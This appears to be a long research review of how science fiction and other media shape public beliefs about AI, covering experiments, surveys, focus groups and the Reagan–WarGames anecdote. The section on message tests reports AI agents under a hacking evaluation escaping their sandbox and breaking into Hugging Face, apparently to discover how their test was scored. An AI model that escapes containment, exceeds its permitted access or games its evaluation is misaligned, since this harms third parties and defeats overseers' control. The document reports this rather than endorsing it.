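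People outside laboratories also choose their stories. Wimmer and colleagues asked participants about their attitude to refugees and then let them choose a story labelled as fiction, a story labelled as true or a factual account, all favourable to migrants. In the first experiment, with 548 people, those with negative attitudes were more inclined to avoid the stories than the factual text. A second experiment with 1,023 people didn't show this, but the pattern held when the researchers combined the two. Labelling a story as fiction rather than true made no difference. If the same is true of AI, people who think the danger is exaggerated may avoid a film about it, and an experiment that makes them watch it would overestimate its influence.

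Nearly all the outcomes are opinions that people report straight after reading. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development that participants could sign, which is closer to a real action, but their main results are ratings. What people say in a study can differ from what they do later, a problem campaigners also face when they test messages in focus groups.

The experiments also mostly measure which way beliefs moved, not whether they became more accurate. After the Harvard event, newcomers gave a higher probability of catastrophe. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, so the newcomers ended up further from the typical expert than they started. This doesn't show that they were wrong, since experts disagree widely and the newcomers were asked to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But a researcher who counts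 a rise in concern as a success or a failure is assuming an answer to whether it made people's beliefs more accurate.

Some aspects of understanding have right answers, and a few researchers have begun to measure something closer to them. One study went slightly beyond ratings of concern. Participants who read AI-generated stories about health-care tools, such as stress monitors and mental health chatbots, spread their answers more evenly across 17 types of harm than people who hadn't read any. But noticing more kinds of harm doesn't mean judging them correctly. Psychologists who study memory use a stricter method, in which people read a story containing true and false information and then take a quiz about the real world. Readers typically repeat some of both. Researchers could apply this method to AI by showing one group *The Social Dilemma* and another only its interviews, without the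 acted scenes, and then asking both why an insulting post might appear at the top of a feed.

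## Surveys of science fiction audiences

Several surveys compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. They cover years of viewing, which the experiments could not, but people choose how much they watch, so a difference between the groups may have causes other than viewing.

### Cultivation theory

In the 1970s, the American communication scholar George Gerbner developed cultivation theory, which proposes that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to believe that the real world resembles the one on the screen. His main example was violence, which heavy viewers tended to think was more common than it is. *Audience Research*, from museum.tv, stresses that the theory deals with television as a whole, not the effect of any one programme or genre.

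Researchers test cultivation theory by first measuring something on television, such as the share of characters who suffer violence, and then asking light and heavy viewers how common it is in real life. If heavy viewers' answers are closer to the television figure, cultivation may be the reason.

Audiences can now choose among hundreds of channels, so some researchers study one genre at a time. *A Narrative Perspective on Genre-Specific Cultivation* (Bilandzic and Busselle, 2012) notes that murder is essential to most crime dramas and almost absent from sitcoms. Viewers can therefore learn about a subject almost entirely from one genre. They may once have learned about thinking machines this way, from science fiction.

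Bilandzic and Busselle also separate the facts viewers learn from the attitudes they form. Someone who watches many romantic comedies may learn that couples often lie, and may conclude either that lying is unforgivable or that an apology is enough to repair the harm. Similarly, someone who has seen many films about brilliant computers may come to expect such computers without deciding whether they want them.

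Cultivation effects are usually small. Researchers who pooled 406 samples collected since the 1970s found an average correlation of 0.107, so viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's answers. The relationship was slightly stronger for television as a whole than for single genres.

Nobody has a representative count of how often fictional AIs threaten people, and the average AI in Osawa and colleagues' sample was fairly friendly. But the most famous films are frightening, so it is reasonable to expect regular viewers to be warier of AI than other people are. For other technologies, several surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction tend to be more supportive, including of therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes. Autonomous weapons are an exception, since Young and Carpenter found more opposition among people who had seen many of the films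 on their list.

### Mind uploading and terraforming

In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind into a computer, and terraforming, which would alter another planet so that people could live there. Both technologies exist only in fiction and in proposals. Respondents rated how much they supported developing each one, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), and how likely they thought it was to happen, from 0 to 3.

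Respondents also reported how often they watched science fiction, on a four-step scale from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, and how absorbed they felt while watching. The table shows how much the answers rose with each step up these scales, after the researchers allowed for age, income, politics, science news and other factors. The last column combines the direct link between viewing and the answers with any link that runs through absorption.

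| What people judged | Viewing alone | Absorption | Viewing, including through absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for mind uploading | +0.27 | not significant | +0.31 |
| Support for terraforming | not significant | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Likelihood of mind uploading | not significant | +0.09 | not significant |
| Likelihood of terraforming | not significant | +0.16 | +0.08 |

On these figures, someone who watches science fiction nearly every day would score about 0.9 points higher on support for mind uploading than a similar person who rarely watches it. That is a large gap on a 0-to-4 scale, especially since many stories about uploading are grim, such as the *Black Mirror* episode about a man who keeps copied minds as prisoners and servants. Following science news was even more strongly linked to support for both technologies, at 0.42 and 0.41 points per step.

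Absorption seems to matter for one technology and viewing for the other, but the reason is harder to establish. The researchers asked the absorption questions only of people who watched science fiction at least a few times a month and scored everyone else zero. The absorption score therefore partly reflects whether a person watches the genre regularly, which makes absorption and viewing hard to separate.

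These results are only indirect evidence about AI risk. Neither terraforming nor mind uploading exists yet, so respondents can support them without having lost a job to them or seen news reports of accidents. Mind uploading also offers its users a possible escape from death, while much of the harm from AI falls on people who didn't choose to use it. Most importantly, people can support developing a technology without believing it is safe. Many AI researchers want to build more capable systems and also think there is some chance of disaster.

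### Support for AI

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again six months later. Both times they asked how much people supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 is the strongest support for AI. In the first survey, they also asked how often people watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology.

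Survey data showed no clear overall relationship between watching science fiction and support for AI. In March 2020, each step up the viewing scale was associated with 0.04 more points of support. For the change in support over the next six months, the figure was 0.02 (standard error 0.03). Neither result is statistically significant. The corresponding figures for technology news were 0.11 and 0.10, both statistically significant.

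Brewer and colleagues also asked people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. Regular viewers were more likely to do so, but they were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger. People who named a fictional AI were about as supportive of AI as everyone else. Interviews are better than surveys for finding out why people mention films.

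The results were more complicated when the researchers looked at combinations of habits. The table shows the support their model predicts in the second survey.

| Other habit | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows technology news regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about technology regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

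Science fiction viewers who also followed the news became more supportive of AI, while those who often talked about technology became less supportive. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage made the friendly machines seem realistic and the hostile ones exaggerated. Of 114 American news stories about AI from that period, 55% presented it as a source of progress and 33% as a danger. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because hostile machines are more interesting to talk about than helpful ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them.

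The combinations matter less than the table suggests, since together they raised the share of variation the model explains only from 48.5% to 49.3%. The average respondent watched science fiction only a few times a month, so the figure of 1.77 probably depends on a few people. The positive effect of the news may also have faded, since it depended on favourable coverage in 2020.

The mind uploading study cites Brewer and colleagues' survey as evidence that science fiction viewers are more supportive of AI, but the survey found this only among viewers who followed technology news. The puzzle is therefore smaller for AI than it first seems, because the survey that tested the question most directly found neither the fear that famous films might produce nor general enthusiasm.

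### Films that seem realistic

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, with quotas for age, education and gender. They asked respondents whether entertainment media showed AI realistically, not how much they watched. Of those who took a side, 455 said it did and 175 said it didn't. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, and the first two rows exclude neutral answers.

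| What people believed | Among those who find the portrayals realistic | Among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| They could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| They are optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

In one survey, people who found films about AI realistic were more open to loving a machine and less likely to mention lost jobs or surveillance. Nader and colleagues suspect this is because films tend to focus on romance and destruction, while news reports cover employment and privacy.

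The difference on world takeover is the most relevant to existential risk and also the weakest. Nader and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005 for it, but their counts give about 0.19, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large. They also found no significant link between getting information about AI from entertainment and believing that AI could take over the world.

Even the stronger differences don't show that films changed anyone's mind. A man who already thinks he could love a machine will probably find *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, more believable than other people do. The survey also measured how realistic people think films are, which can be the same whether they have seen two or two hundred.

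About 65% of the survey's respondents said they had used digital recommendation systems, but only 47% considered them to be AI. By comparison, 77% considered self-driving cars to be AI, though few had ever used one. A viewer of *The Social Dilemma* could therefore become much more worried about recommendation systems and still give the same answers to a survey about "AI".

### Asking people what influenced them

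Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked people whether science fiction had influenced their views of AI. Of 121 respondents, 113 said it had at least a slight influence, including 16 who called it extremely influential. In a similar survey of 151 students at an Indian university, 67.5% said science fiction films were a primary influence.

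These numbers are probably too high for the general public. Santos and colleagues recruited people through Reddit forums, including ones for science fiction fans, and then through their own contacts, and 41 of the 121 respondents had doctorates. People are also poor judges of what has shaped their opinions. A fan may credit a favourite novel with ideas that came from the news, and someone who dismisses the genre may have absorbed more of it than they realise. Santos and colleagues didn't ask whether fiction had made people more hopeful or more fearful, so a person whom *Star Trek* made hopeful would give the same answer as a person whom *The Terminator* frightened.

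SWPS University's *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* compared science fiction with public opinion in Poland, but did not ask whether the stories had influenced those opinions. Students analysed science fiction films and series, and the polling company Ipsos interviewed a representative sample of 1,008 Poles in May 2023. The most common fears were of AI in human form (48%), AI that no longer depends on people (47%) and close bonds between people and machines (45%).

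All three are familiar film plots, but the results don't show whether films are the source of these fears, because they don't separate people who watch science fiction from people who don't. Respondents may have found the fears easy to choose for other reasons, perhaps because chatbots that imitate conversation were already popular by May 2023. If films were the source, the fear of a human form should be more common among people who have seen more of them, and Ipsos could have checked this with one extra question.

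### Why viewers might be more supportive

The most obvious explanation for the positive link between watching science fiction and supporting other technologies is self-selection. People who already like new technology choose to watch science fiction. Self-selection can even hide a negative effect, in which watching science fiction makes people less supportive.

Suppose 300 people in a group of 1,000 are technology enthusiasts. Their support for AI starts at 3.2 on the 0–4 scale, and everyone else's starts at 2.2. Suppose also that 60% of the enthusiasts and 20% of the others watch science fiction, and that watching it lowers a person's support by 0.2.

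| Group | People | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts who watch | 180 | 3.0 |
| Others who watch | 140 | 2.0 |
| Enthusiasts who don't watch | 120 | 3.2 |
| Others who don't watch | 560 | 2.2 |

In this example, viewers average 2.56 and non-viewers 2.38, so a survey would find viewers more supportive even though science fiction made every one of them less supportive. Adjusting for age and education removes only the part of this bias that those measures capture.

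Brewer and colleagues dealt with much of this by measuring how each person's support changed over six months. That removes any difference that already existed in March 2020, but also any effect films had on people before then. A respondent in her forties may have first seen *The Terminator* as a child. Cultivation is supposed to work over years, so a change over six months may miss most of it.

Another possibility is that viewers who have spent many hours with imaginary robots find real ones less strange. Consistent with this, a survey that University of Delaware researchers oversaw found that 63% of people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa supported developing AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't. But self-selection is a problem here too, because people who dislike the idea of AI are less likely to use a voice assistant. The film about a robot carer also made students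 feel that they understood such robots, but it didn't make them clearly more willing to use one.

Frightening stories may also excite people about the technology they show, because viewers may remember the technology and forget the moral. David Kirby, who studies how scientists and filmmakers work together, argues that films can act as prototypes by showing a technology in use before anyone has built it. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality, is often cited as a film that made people enthusiastic about the real technology.

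Researchers could test these explanations by asking the same people about their viewing and opinions every year, ideally starting in adolescence. If self-selection is the main cause, support for technology should precede viewing. Brewer and colleagues measured viewing only once, so their data can't show which came first. If familiarity is the cause, worry should fall as viewing rises, documentaries should reduce it about as much as fiction does, and people who know least should change most. If frightening prototypes excite people, support should rise only for technologies that appear in the films they saw, while worry about those technologies stays the same or grows.

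Testing the last idea requires separate questions about support and danger, but Brewer and colleagues' score covers only whether AI should be developed, funded or banned. The surveys also treat science fiction as a single category, so someone who watches a space travel series every night counts as a heavy viewer even if no AI appears in it.

### Could fiction explain the rise in concern?

Americans have become much more worried about AI since Brewer's and Nader's surveys. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. It was still 50% in June 2025. Other polls suggest that concern has grown since then. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, more than half of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April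 2025. In an NBC News poll the same month, a majority of registered voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

Most of the rise in Pew's figures came within eight months, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the stock of films and novels hardly changed. A rough calculation from Brewer and colleagues' results suggests that extra viewing could have contributed little. If concern follows a bell curve, an increase from 38% to 52% requires the average person to move by about 0.36 standard deviations. If every American had moved up one step on the viewing scale, for example from watching science fiction a few times a month to a few times a week, support for AI would have fallen by about 0.04 standard deviations at the pessimistic end of the survey's margin of error. That is roughly a tenth of the required change, and such a surge in viewing within eight months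 is also very unlikely.

This calculation treats support and concern as opposites, which they aren't quite, and assumes that fiction works through recent viewing. Older films could also matter, because when people start talking about a new product, they may compare it to a film they saw twenty years ago. The fall in support among viewers who often talked about technology fits this idea only loosely. If the idea is right, fiction would not explain why concern rose in 2023, but it might help explain what people were afraid of.

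The rise between 2025 and 2026 is even harder to attribute. During those months, more people used chatbots, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT, and juries found against Meta. *AI 2027*, the last *Mission: Impossible* film and Yudkowsky and Soares's book also appeared. National polls measure the combined effect, and because these changes reached the whole country at about the same time, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

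Surveys timed around a film's release could partly separate its effect on viewers from the views they already held. Pollsters could question the same people shortly before and after a major film about AI comes out, and compare those who saw it in the first week with those who had tickets for the second. Both groups wanted to see the film and would have read the same news. If only the first group became more worried, the film would be the most likely cause.

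## Interviews and focus groups

A survey respondent who mentions *The Terminator* when asked about AI may have got her opinion from the film, or may be using the film as a quick way to explain an opinion she got elsewhere, and her answer would look the same either way. In a long interview or group discussion, researchers can hear how people go on to talk about a film after they mention it.

### Fiction as a resource

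Some sociologists treat stories as a resource that people use to make a point, rather than as a source of beliefs. In *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter trace this approach to William Gamson's *Talking Politics* (1992). Gamson argued that when people talk, they combine what they need from the media with their own experience and what others have told them, so the media don't determine what they think. A film title is especially useful because it stands for a whole plot that the listener probably knows.

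In *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) examined how people in England and Wales used fiction to talk about genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cells and cloning, and nanotechnology. They held 20 focus groups with 133 people, who named more than 40 books and films. Most groups discussed all three subjects, so the same people talked about technologies that fiction treats very differently. The researchers had also counted references to fiction in six months of British newspaper articles.

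| Technology | Press articles that referred to fiction | Where participants' ideas mostly came from | Concern in the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 26% | Fiction such as *Star Trek*, sometimes the only source | Lowest |
| Stem cells and cloning | 13% (human genetics) | News, with many references to films about clones | In between |
| GM crops | 9% | News, with almost no fiction | Highest |

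If frightening stories were the main cause of worry, the order in the last column should be reversed. The three technologies also differ in other respects, so the comparison doesn't show that fiction calms people. But it is evidence against blaming fiction for resistance to GM crops. Participants resisted them because they distrusted companies such as Monsanto, thought nobody had consulted them, and remembered BSE ("mad cow disease").

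"Frankenstein" came up in about half the groups, usually as shorthand for scientists overreaching. One participant instead used "Frankenfoods" to ridicule fear of GM food, joking about monster carrots chasing people down the street. Mulkay's *Frankenstein and the Debate Over Embryo Research* found similar flexibility in the British press and Parliament in the 1980s, where people could use negative images from science fiction for their own purposes.

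Participants who took a fictional danger seriously usually backed up their concern with a real example, such as the thalidomide disaster, the nuclear bomb or the invasion of Iraq. The only group with strong reservations about nanotechnology was a discussion group of Muslim women. They mentioned fictional devices that identify people on sight, and connected these devices with the suspicion they had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

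Only one of the 20 groups clearly mistook fiction for fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research, and they imagined a clone as a copy of the same age that would think, speak and blink exactly like the original. After the researcher explained the science, they concluded that films had misled them. People can therefore get beliefs from fiction, at least when they know almost nothing else about a subject.

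Hughes and Kitzinger warn that people like to present themselves as sophisticated viewers, so their claims to be unaffected by fiction aren't reliable. *Learning From Fiction* (2009) draws on research in psychology to argue that stories can change which developments people think likely and how they weigh the risks. This influence may be unconscious, so a focus group could easily miss it.

### Students in Budapest

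Vicsek and Pinter studied how people talk about AI itself. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022 and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025, after ChatGPT and similar programs had become common. They left out STEM students and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future with AI and robots, without considering how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. The students' answers to the two questions differed greatly. Most earlier research had not separated imagination from expectation.

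The students quickly came up with bad futures. One described everything in flames and people fighting robots, then added that the scene probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. About a third of the students named a well-known work instead of describing a future. Asked for a negative future, one said only "Like the Matrix!" The students talked about uprisings, rule by machines, people becoming useless and people losing touch with each other, which are close to the fears Cave and Dihal had found in fiction.

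The students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and general. One student hoped for better healthcare, better education and more security in every country. Others described robots that cook and wash the dishes, or a house that obeys spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter found only a few references to hopeful science fiction in the 60 interviews, and the titles were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. *Elysium* is about a space station reserved for the rich, so some students may have been thinking of a film's pleasant opening scenes rather than its plot. More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about.

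Few of them expected the films to come true. Two of the 60 regarded science fiction as highly realistic and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought that it exaggerated something real, and one student called the stories "terribly amplified". They placed the worst scenes one or two hundred years away, if they expected them at all, but thought that milder versions could be real. A few had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

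Students who disliked science fiction still used it. Fifty of the 60 students brought it up without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another knew about machine takeovers only from friends and internet jokes.

This matters for the surveys in the previous section, which compare people who watch science fiction with people who don't. If the second group learns the plots from memes and conversation, the comparison will miss part of fiction's influence.

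In the first wave of interviews, in 2021 and 2022, many students had never used anything more advanced than a voice assistant such as Siri, which several didn't regard as real AI, and they often drew mainly on films when discussing AI. Many students in the second wave had used ChatGPT or an image generator. They relied less on films and talked more about false information, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought using AI had shown them that the films exaggerated, while others found the films more believable now that a program could hold a fluent conversation.

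These were different students, and news coverage of AI had also grown, so the interviews can't isolate the effect of using a chatbot. But the change fits Gamson's account, in which personal experience competes with the media as a resource. It also resembles the British finding that fiction mattered most for the technology people knew least about.

### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter use the term "AI futures imagination gap" for the difference in people's ability to imagine and describe good and bad futures with AI. Their students wanted good outcomes and often expected them, but found bad ones easier to describe. Vicsek and Pinter attribute this to popular culture, which had given the students many detailed stories of disaster and hardly any of success.

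They argue that this gap reduces politics to preventing harm, because people who can't picture a good future in any detail will find it hard to debate one or work towards it. The dangers people can picture best are also remote, which may draw attention away from biased software and lost jobs. A real danger may also be easy to dismiss because it resembles a film.

As a remedy, they recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to find the steps that would lead there. They also mention the Future of Life Institute's contests for stories set in a plausible and positive 2045. They caution that visions presented as good for all humanity may mostly suit technology firms and people in wealthy countries.

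The interviews are good evidence that these students had such a gap, but they can't support the claims about politics, because Vicsek and Pinter didn't measure what anyone did as a citizen. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some reason to doubt the claim about attention, since headlines about extinction didn't make people discount present harms.

The explanation is also uncertain. A bad future may be easier to describe whatever films people have seen, because a single disaster can ruin a society, whereas a good society needs many things to go right. Researchers could test this by asking the same students about GM crops, about which Hughes and Kitzinger's participants could name hardly any stories. If the students' good futures were again much vaguer than their bad ones, a lack of hopeful films could not be the whole explanation.

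Participants in Hughes and Kitzinger's groups knew plenty of hopeful fiction. They pointed out that *Star Trek* had anticipated mobile phones, and they treated fictional benefits as realistic and fictional dangers as fanciful. Apart from medical advances, they mostly looked forward to conveniences such as cars that park themselves. The students in Budapest also wanted convenience. Both sets of participants could imagine better machines, but the students found it hard to say how people would live together in a world with them, and a film about a helpful robot might not have made this easier.

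Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that 60 students in one capital city can't represent Hungary, let alone other countries. Older or less educated people may be more afraid of AI. The students' references came almost entirely from Western popular culture, and none mentioned Hungarian science fiction, so the results may carry over to other places where people watch Hollywood films.

### Message tests and the Hugging Face incident

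In Budapest, everyday experience of AI partly replaced films as a reference point for thinking about the technology. A dramatic event may have a different effect. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is a memo by the polling firm Engagious on two rounds of American focus groups, which it held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial while listening to messages about AI risk, so researchers could see how they reacted to each sentence.

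The first script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, more details came out about an incident in July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had escaped from their isolated computer environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the second script, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident.

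The firm reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future risks that people in the first round had thought implausible now seemed possible. Participants also began to mention fiction, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, specific episodes of *Star Trek*, and *Maximum Overdrive*, a 1986 film in which trucks and other machines attack people.

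Engagious points out that its second script contained the words "science fiction" and "Hollywood", which may have prompted these references. The firm could have tested this by giving half of the groups a script that described the incident without those words.

In a July survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. These results don't support the conclusion, which the first round might suggest, that conservatives care less about AI risk. Conservatives in the focus groups may have distrusted the executives, or may have accepted ordinary risks and doubted only the catastrophic ones.

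The memo is weak evidence about the size of any effect. Engagious gives no number of participants and no dial scores. It also changed other parts of the script, such as replacing the argument that AI is making people dumber with one that it is "dehumanizing". Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, so it had less reason to check whether participants understood the risk accurately. In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

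Before the incident, campaigners had struggled to persuade people with warnings of catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They also work to mobilise the public on AI, so this is another study that tests messages for a cause. They think films are part of the problem, because killer robots and heroes can make an AI takeover seem to audiences like a superhero villain's plot.

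They make an exception for *The Day After* (1983), an American television film about nuclear war, which they credit with changing public opinion. They explain that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. In their view, a frightening story needs a real event near enough for people to believe it could happen to them. The Hugging Face incident may have been such an event for AI, though neither study measured the same people before and after it.

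### A living room that watches its viewers

None of these discussions was about systems that compete for attention. The closest study is *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues, 2024), done with the BBC's research department. It used design fiction, the practice of building objects from an imagined future so that people can try them. The imagined future was a home in which AI uses personal data to adapt a television drama to whoever is watching.

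The installation was in a small caravan with a sofa, a television, bookshelves, coloured lights, a fan and windows that could turn opaque. A voice resembling HAL's in *2001* explained how it would use visitors' data. A robotic arm came out of a cupboard and pointed a camera at their faces. The voice said that a face scan showed a taste for romance, and warned of a medium to high risk of heart disease. It took one pair's "generally agreeable features" as consent to more profiling. Then a short drama played, with lights and gusts of air to match the scenes. At the end, a printer produced a receipt listing the data supposedly used to adapt the drama.

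Researchers outside the caravan staged all of this by watching the visitors and choosing the effects by hand. No software recognised or profiled anyone. The researchers didn't tell visitors this, even afterwards. Some visitors suspected that a person was behind the voice, but Crabtree and colleagues report that nobody treated the experience as mere fiction.

The design borrowed from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's "breaching experiments", which disturb an ordinary situation so that people put into words the rules they normally take for granted. In one, students asked an acquaintance what she meant by saying she had had a flat tyre, and got an angry reply. In the caravan, the researchers made data collection visible to find out what people expect of watching television.

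The researchers interviewed 50 visitors for about 15 minutes each in May and June 2023, 30 of them at a media centre in Salford and 20 at a digital festival in Bath. Most accepted that companies already collect their data everywhere, which one called "part of the covenant we have now", but they still objected to the invented television.

- **Control.** The voice insisted that viewers were in charge, but they felt that the AI was. One disliked having "a machine telling me what I like and what I want to be".
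- **Choice.** A visitor who wanted to make her or his own choices feared "the degradation of our own free will".
- **Shared experience.** If everyone sees a different version of a programme, friends can't easily discuss it.
- **Money.** People expected companies to sell their data, and wondered whether personalisation was for the viewer's benefit or the company's.

The vast majority didn't want such a system at home, although many had enjoyed the lights and the fan. Some would accept an AI that acted more like a concierge, making suggestions but leaving the decision to them. They also asked for a switch to cut off all data, settings that share nothing by default, a way to make the system forget them, and explanations of its decisions. One visitor liked the receipt because it explained the system's decisions, and wanted it to give more detail.

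These answers show that visitors understood surveillance and the companies' motives well, but they said little about engagement optimisation. The scripted voice talked about data and consent, not viewing time, and visitors' comments had the same emphasis. Most of the controls they wanted would not change the system's objective. Switching off a data source limits what the system can predict about a viewer, but the company could still use the remaining data to keep people watching as long as possible. A design fiction about engagement could print a different receipt, showing how many extra minutes of viewing the system expected from each scene it chose.

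The caravan also prompted some of the visitors' worries. The voice asked whether they ever worried about how companies use their data, and the robotic arm would alarm almost anyone. Crabtree and colleagues had no comparison group, and they recruited visitors near a television production centre and at a technology event, where many people already knew the subject.

### Words and beliefs

The BBC had already commissioned a more conventional study, in which the polling company Ipsos discussed scenarios with 150 people in Britain, the United States and Australia. They accepted AI that recommends programmes or makes trailers, but weren't ready for AI that creates and personalises the programmes themselves. Visitors to the caravan, which had a robotic arm and a voice like HAL's, reached roughly the same view. The fiction in the caravan therefore probably drew out opinions that people already held.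 Visitors justified these opinions with examples from real life, such as Google listening to their conversations.

Participants in the Engagious study, by contrast, heard about a real event first and then used films to describe it. The students in Budapest started with films, but when asked what they expected, they described more ordinary versions of the plots. In all three studies, people used fiction mainly to talk about AI, and their reasons for worrying came mostly from other sources.

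Some people base their arguments about AI on films. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults in March and April 2026. A woman in Florida opposed the use of AI in war because in Hollywood films "it never ends well". A woman in Kansas, concerned about the military use of AI, described the news as "like 1984 in reality". Slingshot Strategies published selected quotations and did not count how often people used fiction as a reason or as a comparison.

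Fiction could also influence beliefs in ways that interviewees would attribute to real events. Suppose two people hear about the Hugging Face incident, and both think it six times as likely to happen in a world where AI systems can seriously escape human control as in one where they can't. Before the incident, one had never considered whether this was possible and would have given it a 1% chance. The other had seen many films about it and would have given it 5%. The incident should raise the first person's estimate to about 6% and the second person's to 24%. The second would truthfully say that a news story had changed her mind, although much of the difference between them came from films she saw years earlier.

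The films people compare the incident to can also mislead them about its cause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored. That makes the incident closer to ELOPe's pursuit of success in *Avogadro Corp* than to the machine war in *The Terminator*, though people who mention *The Terminator* may still be right to take the incident seriously. Engagious didn't report what participants thought the agents were trying to do.

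## Claims that fiction moved leaders, engineers and researchers

A president or an inventor can change policy or technology almost alone, so fiction could matter by influencing a few such people even if it hardly moves anyone else. Most of the evidence is anecdotal, and writers have repeated the best anecdotes for decades. An anecdote is more credible if someone recorded the influence at the time, since people asked years later tend to remember a neater sequence of events. It is also more credible if there is a plausible account of what would have happened without the book or film, and if the person telling the story has no stake in it. A claim that fails one of these tests may still be true.

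### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into an American military computer without realising what it is and nearly starts a world war. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), gives the usual account of the film's influence. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, he described the plot to his security advisers and 16 members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey replied that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, ending in a presidential directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

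Records from the time support the outline of the story. White House staff logged the screening on 4 June and the meeting on 8 June in *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), and a White House memo (1983) lists the members of Congress who came. But the log gives only the subject of the meeting. Kaplan reconstructed the conversation more than thirty years later from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Lou Cannon's 1991 book on Reagan had already described the president retelling the plot, according to *On June 3, 1983, "WarGames" premiered*, a post on the forum Democratic Underground. Reagan's reaction to another film is better documented. On 10 October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary (1983) that it had left him "greatly depressed".

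It is harder to say what would have happened without *WarGames*. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who found the answer to Reagan's question, knew that the National Security Agency (NSA) had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that others could do the same to the United States. The government also already had relevant policies, including a 1977 presidential directive on protecting telecommunications and two national policies from 1982, all listed in *NACSI No. 6002*, an NSA instruction.

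NSDD-145 began as a rewrite of the 1977 directive. In the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a draft with a covering note, an official reported that a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to do the rewriting. The official gave no reason and didn't mention the film.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
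| November 1977 | President Carter's administration issues a directive on protecting telecommunications | Official document |
| April and May 1982 | Officials issue two further policies on telecommunications | Official documents |
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* | White House log |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan retells the plot and questions Vessey | Later accounts (the log confirms the meeting) |
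| Mid-June 1983 | Vessey gives his answer | Later accounts |
| 29 August 1983 | The group rewriting the 1977 directive first meets | CIA note |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 | The directive |

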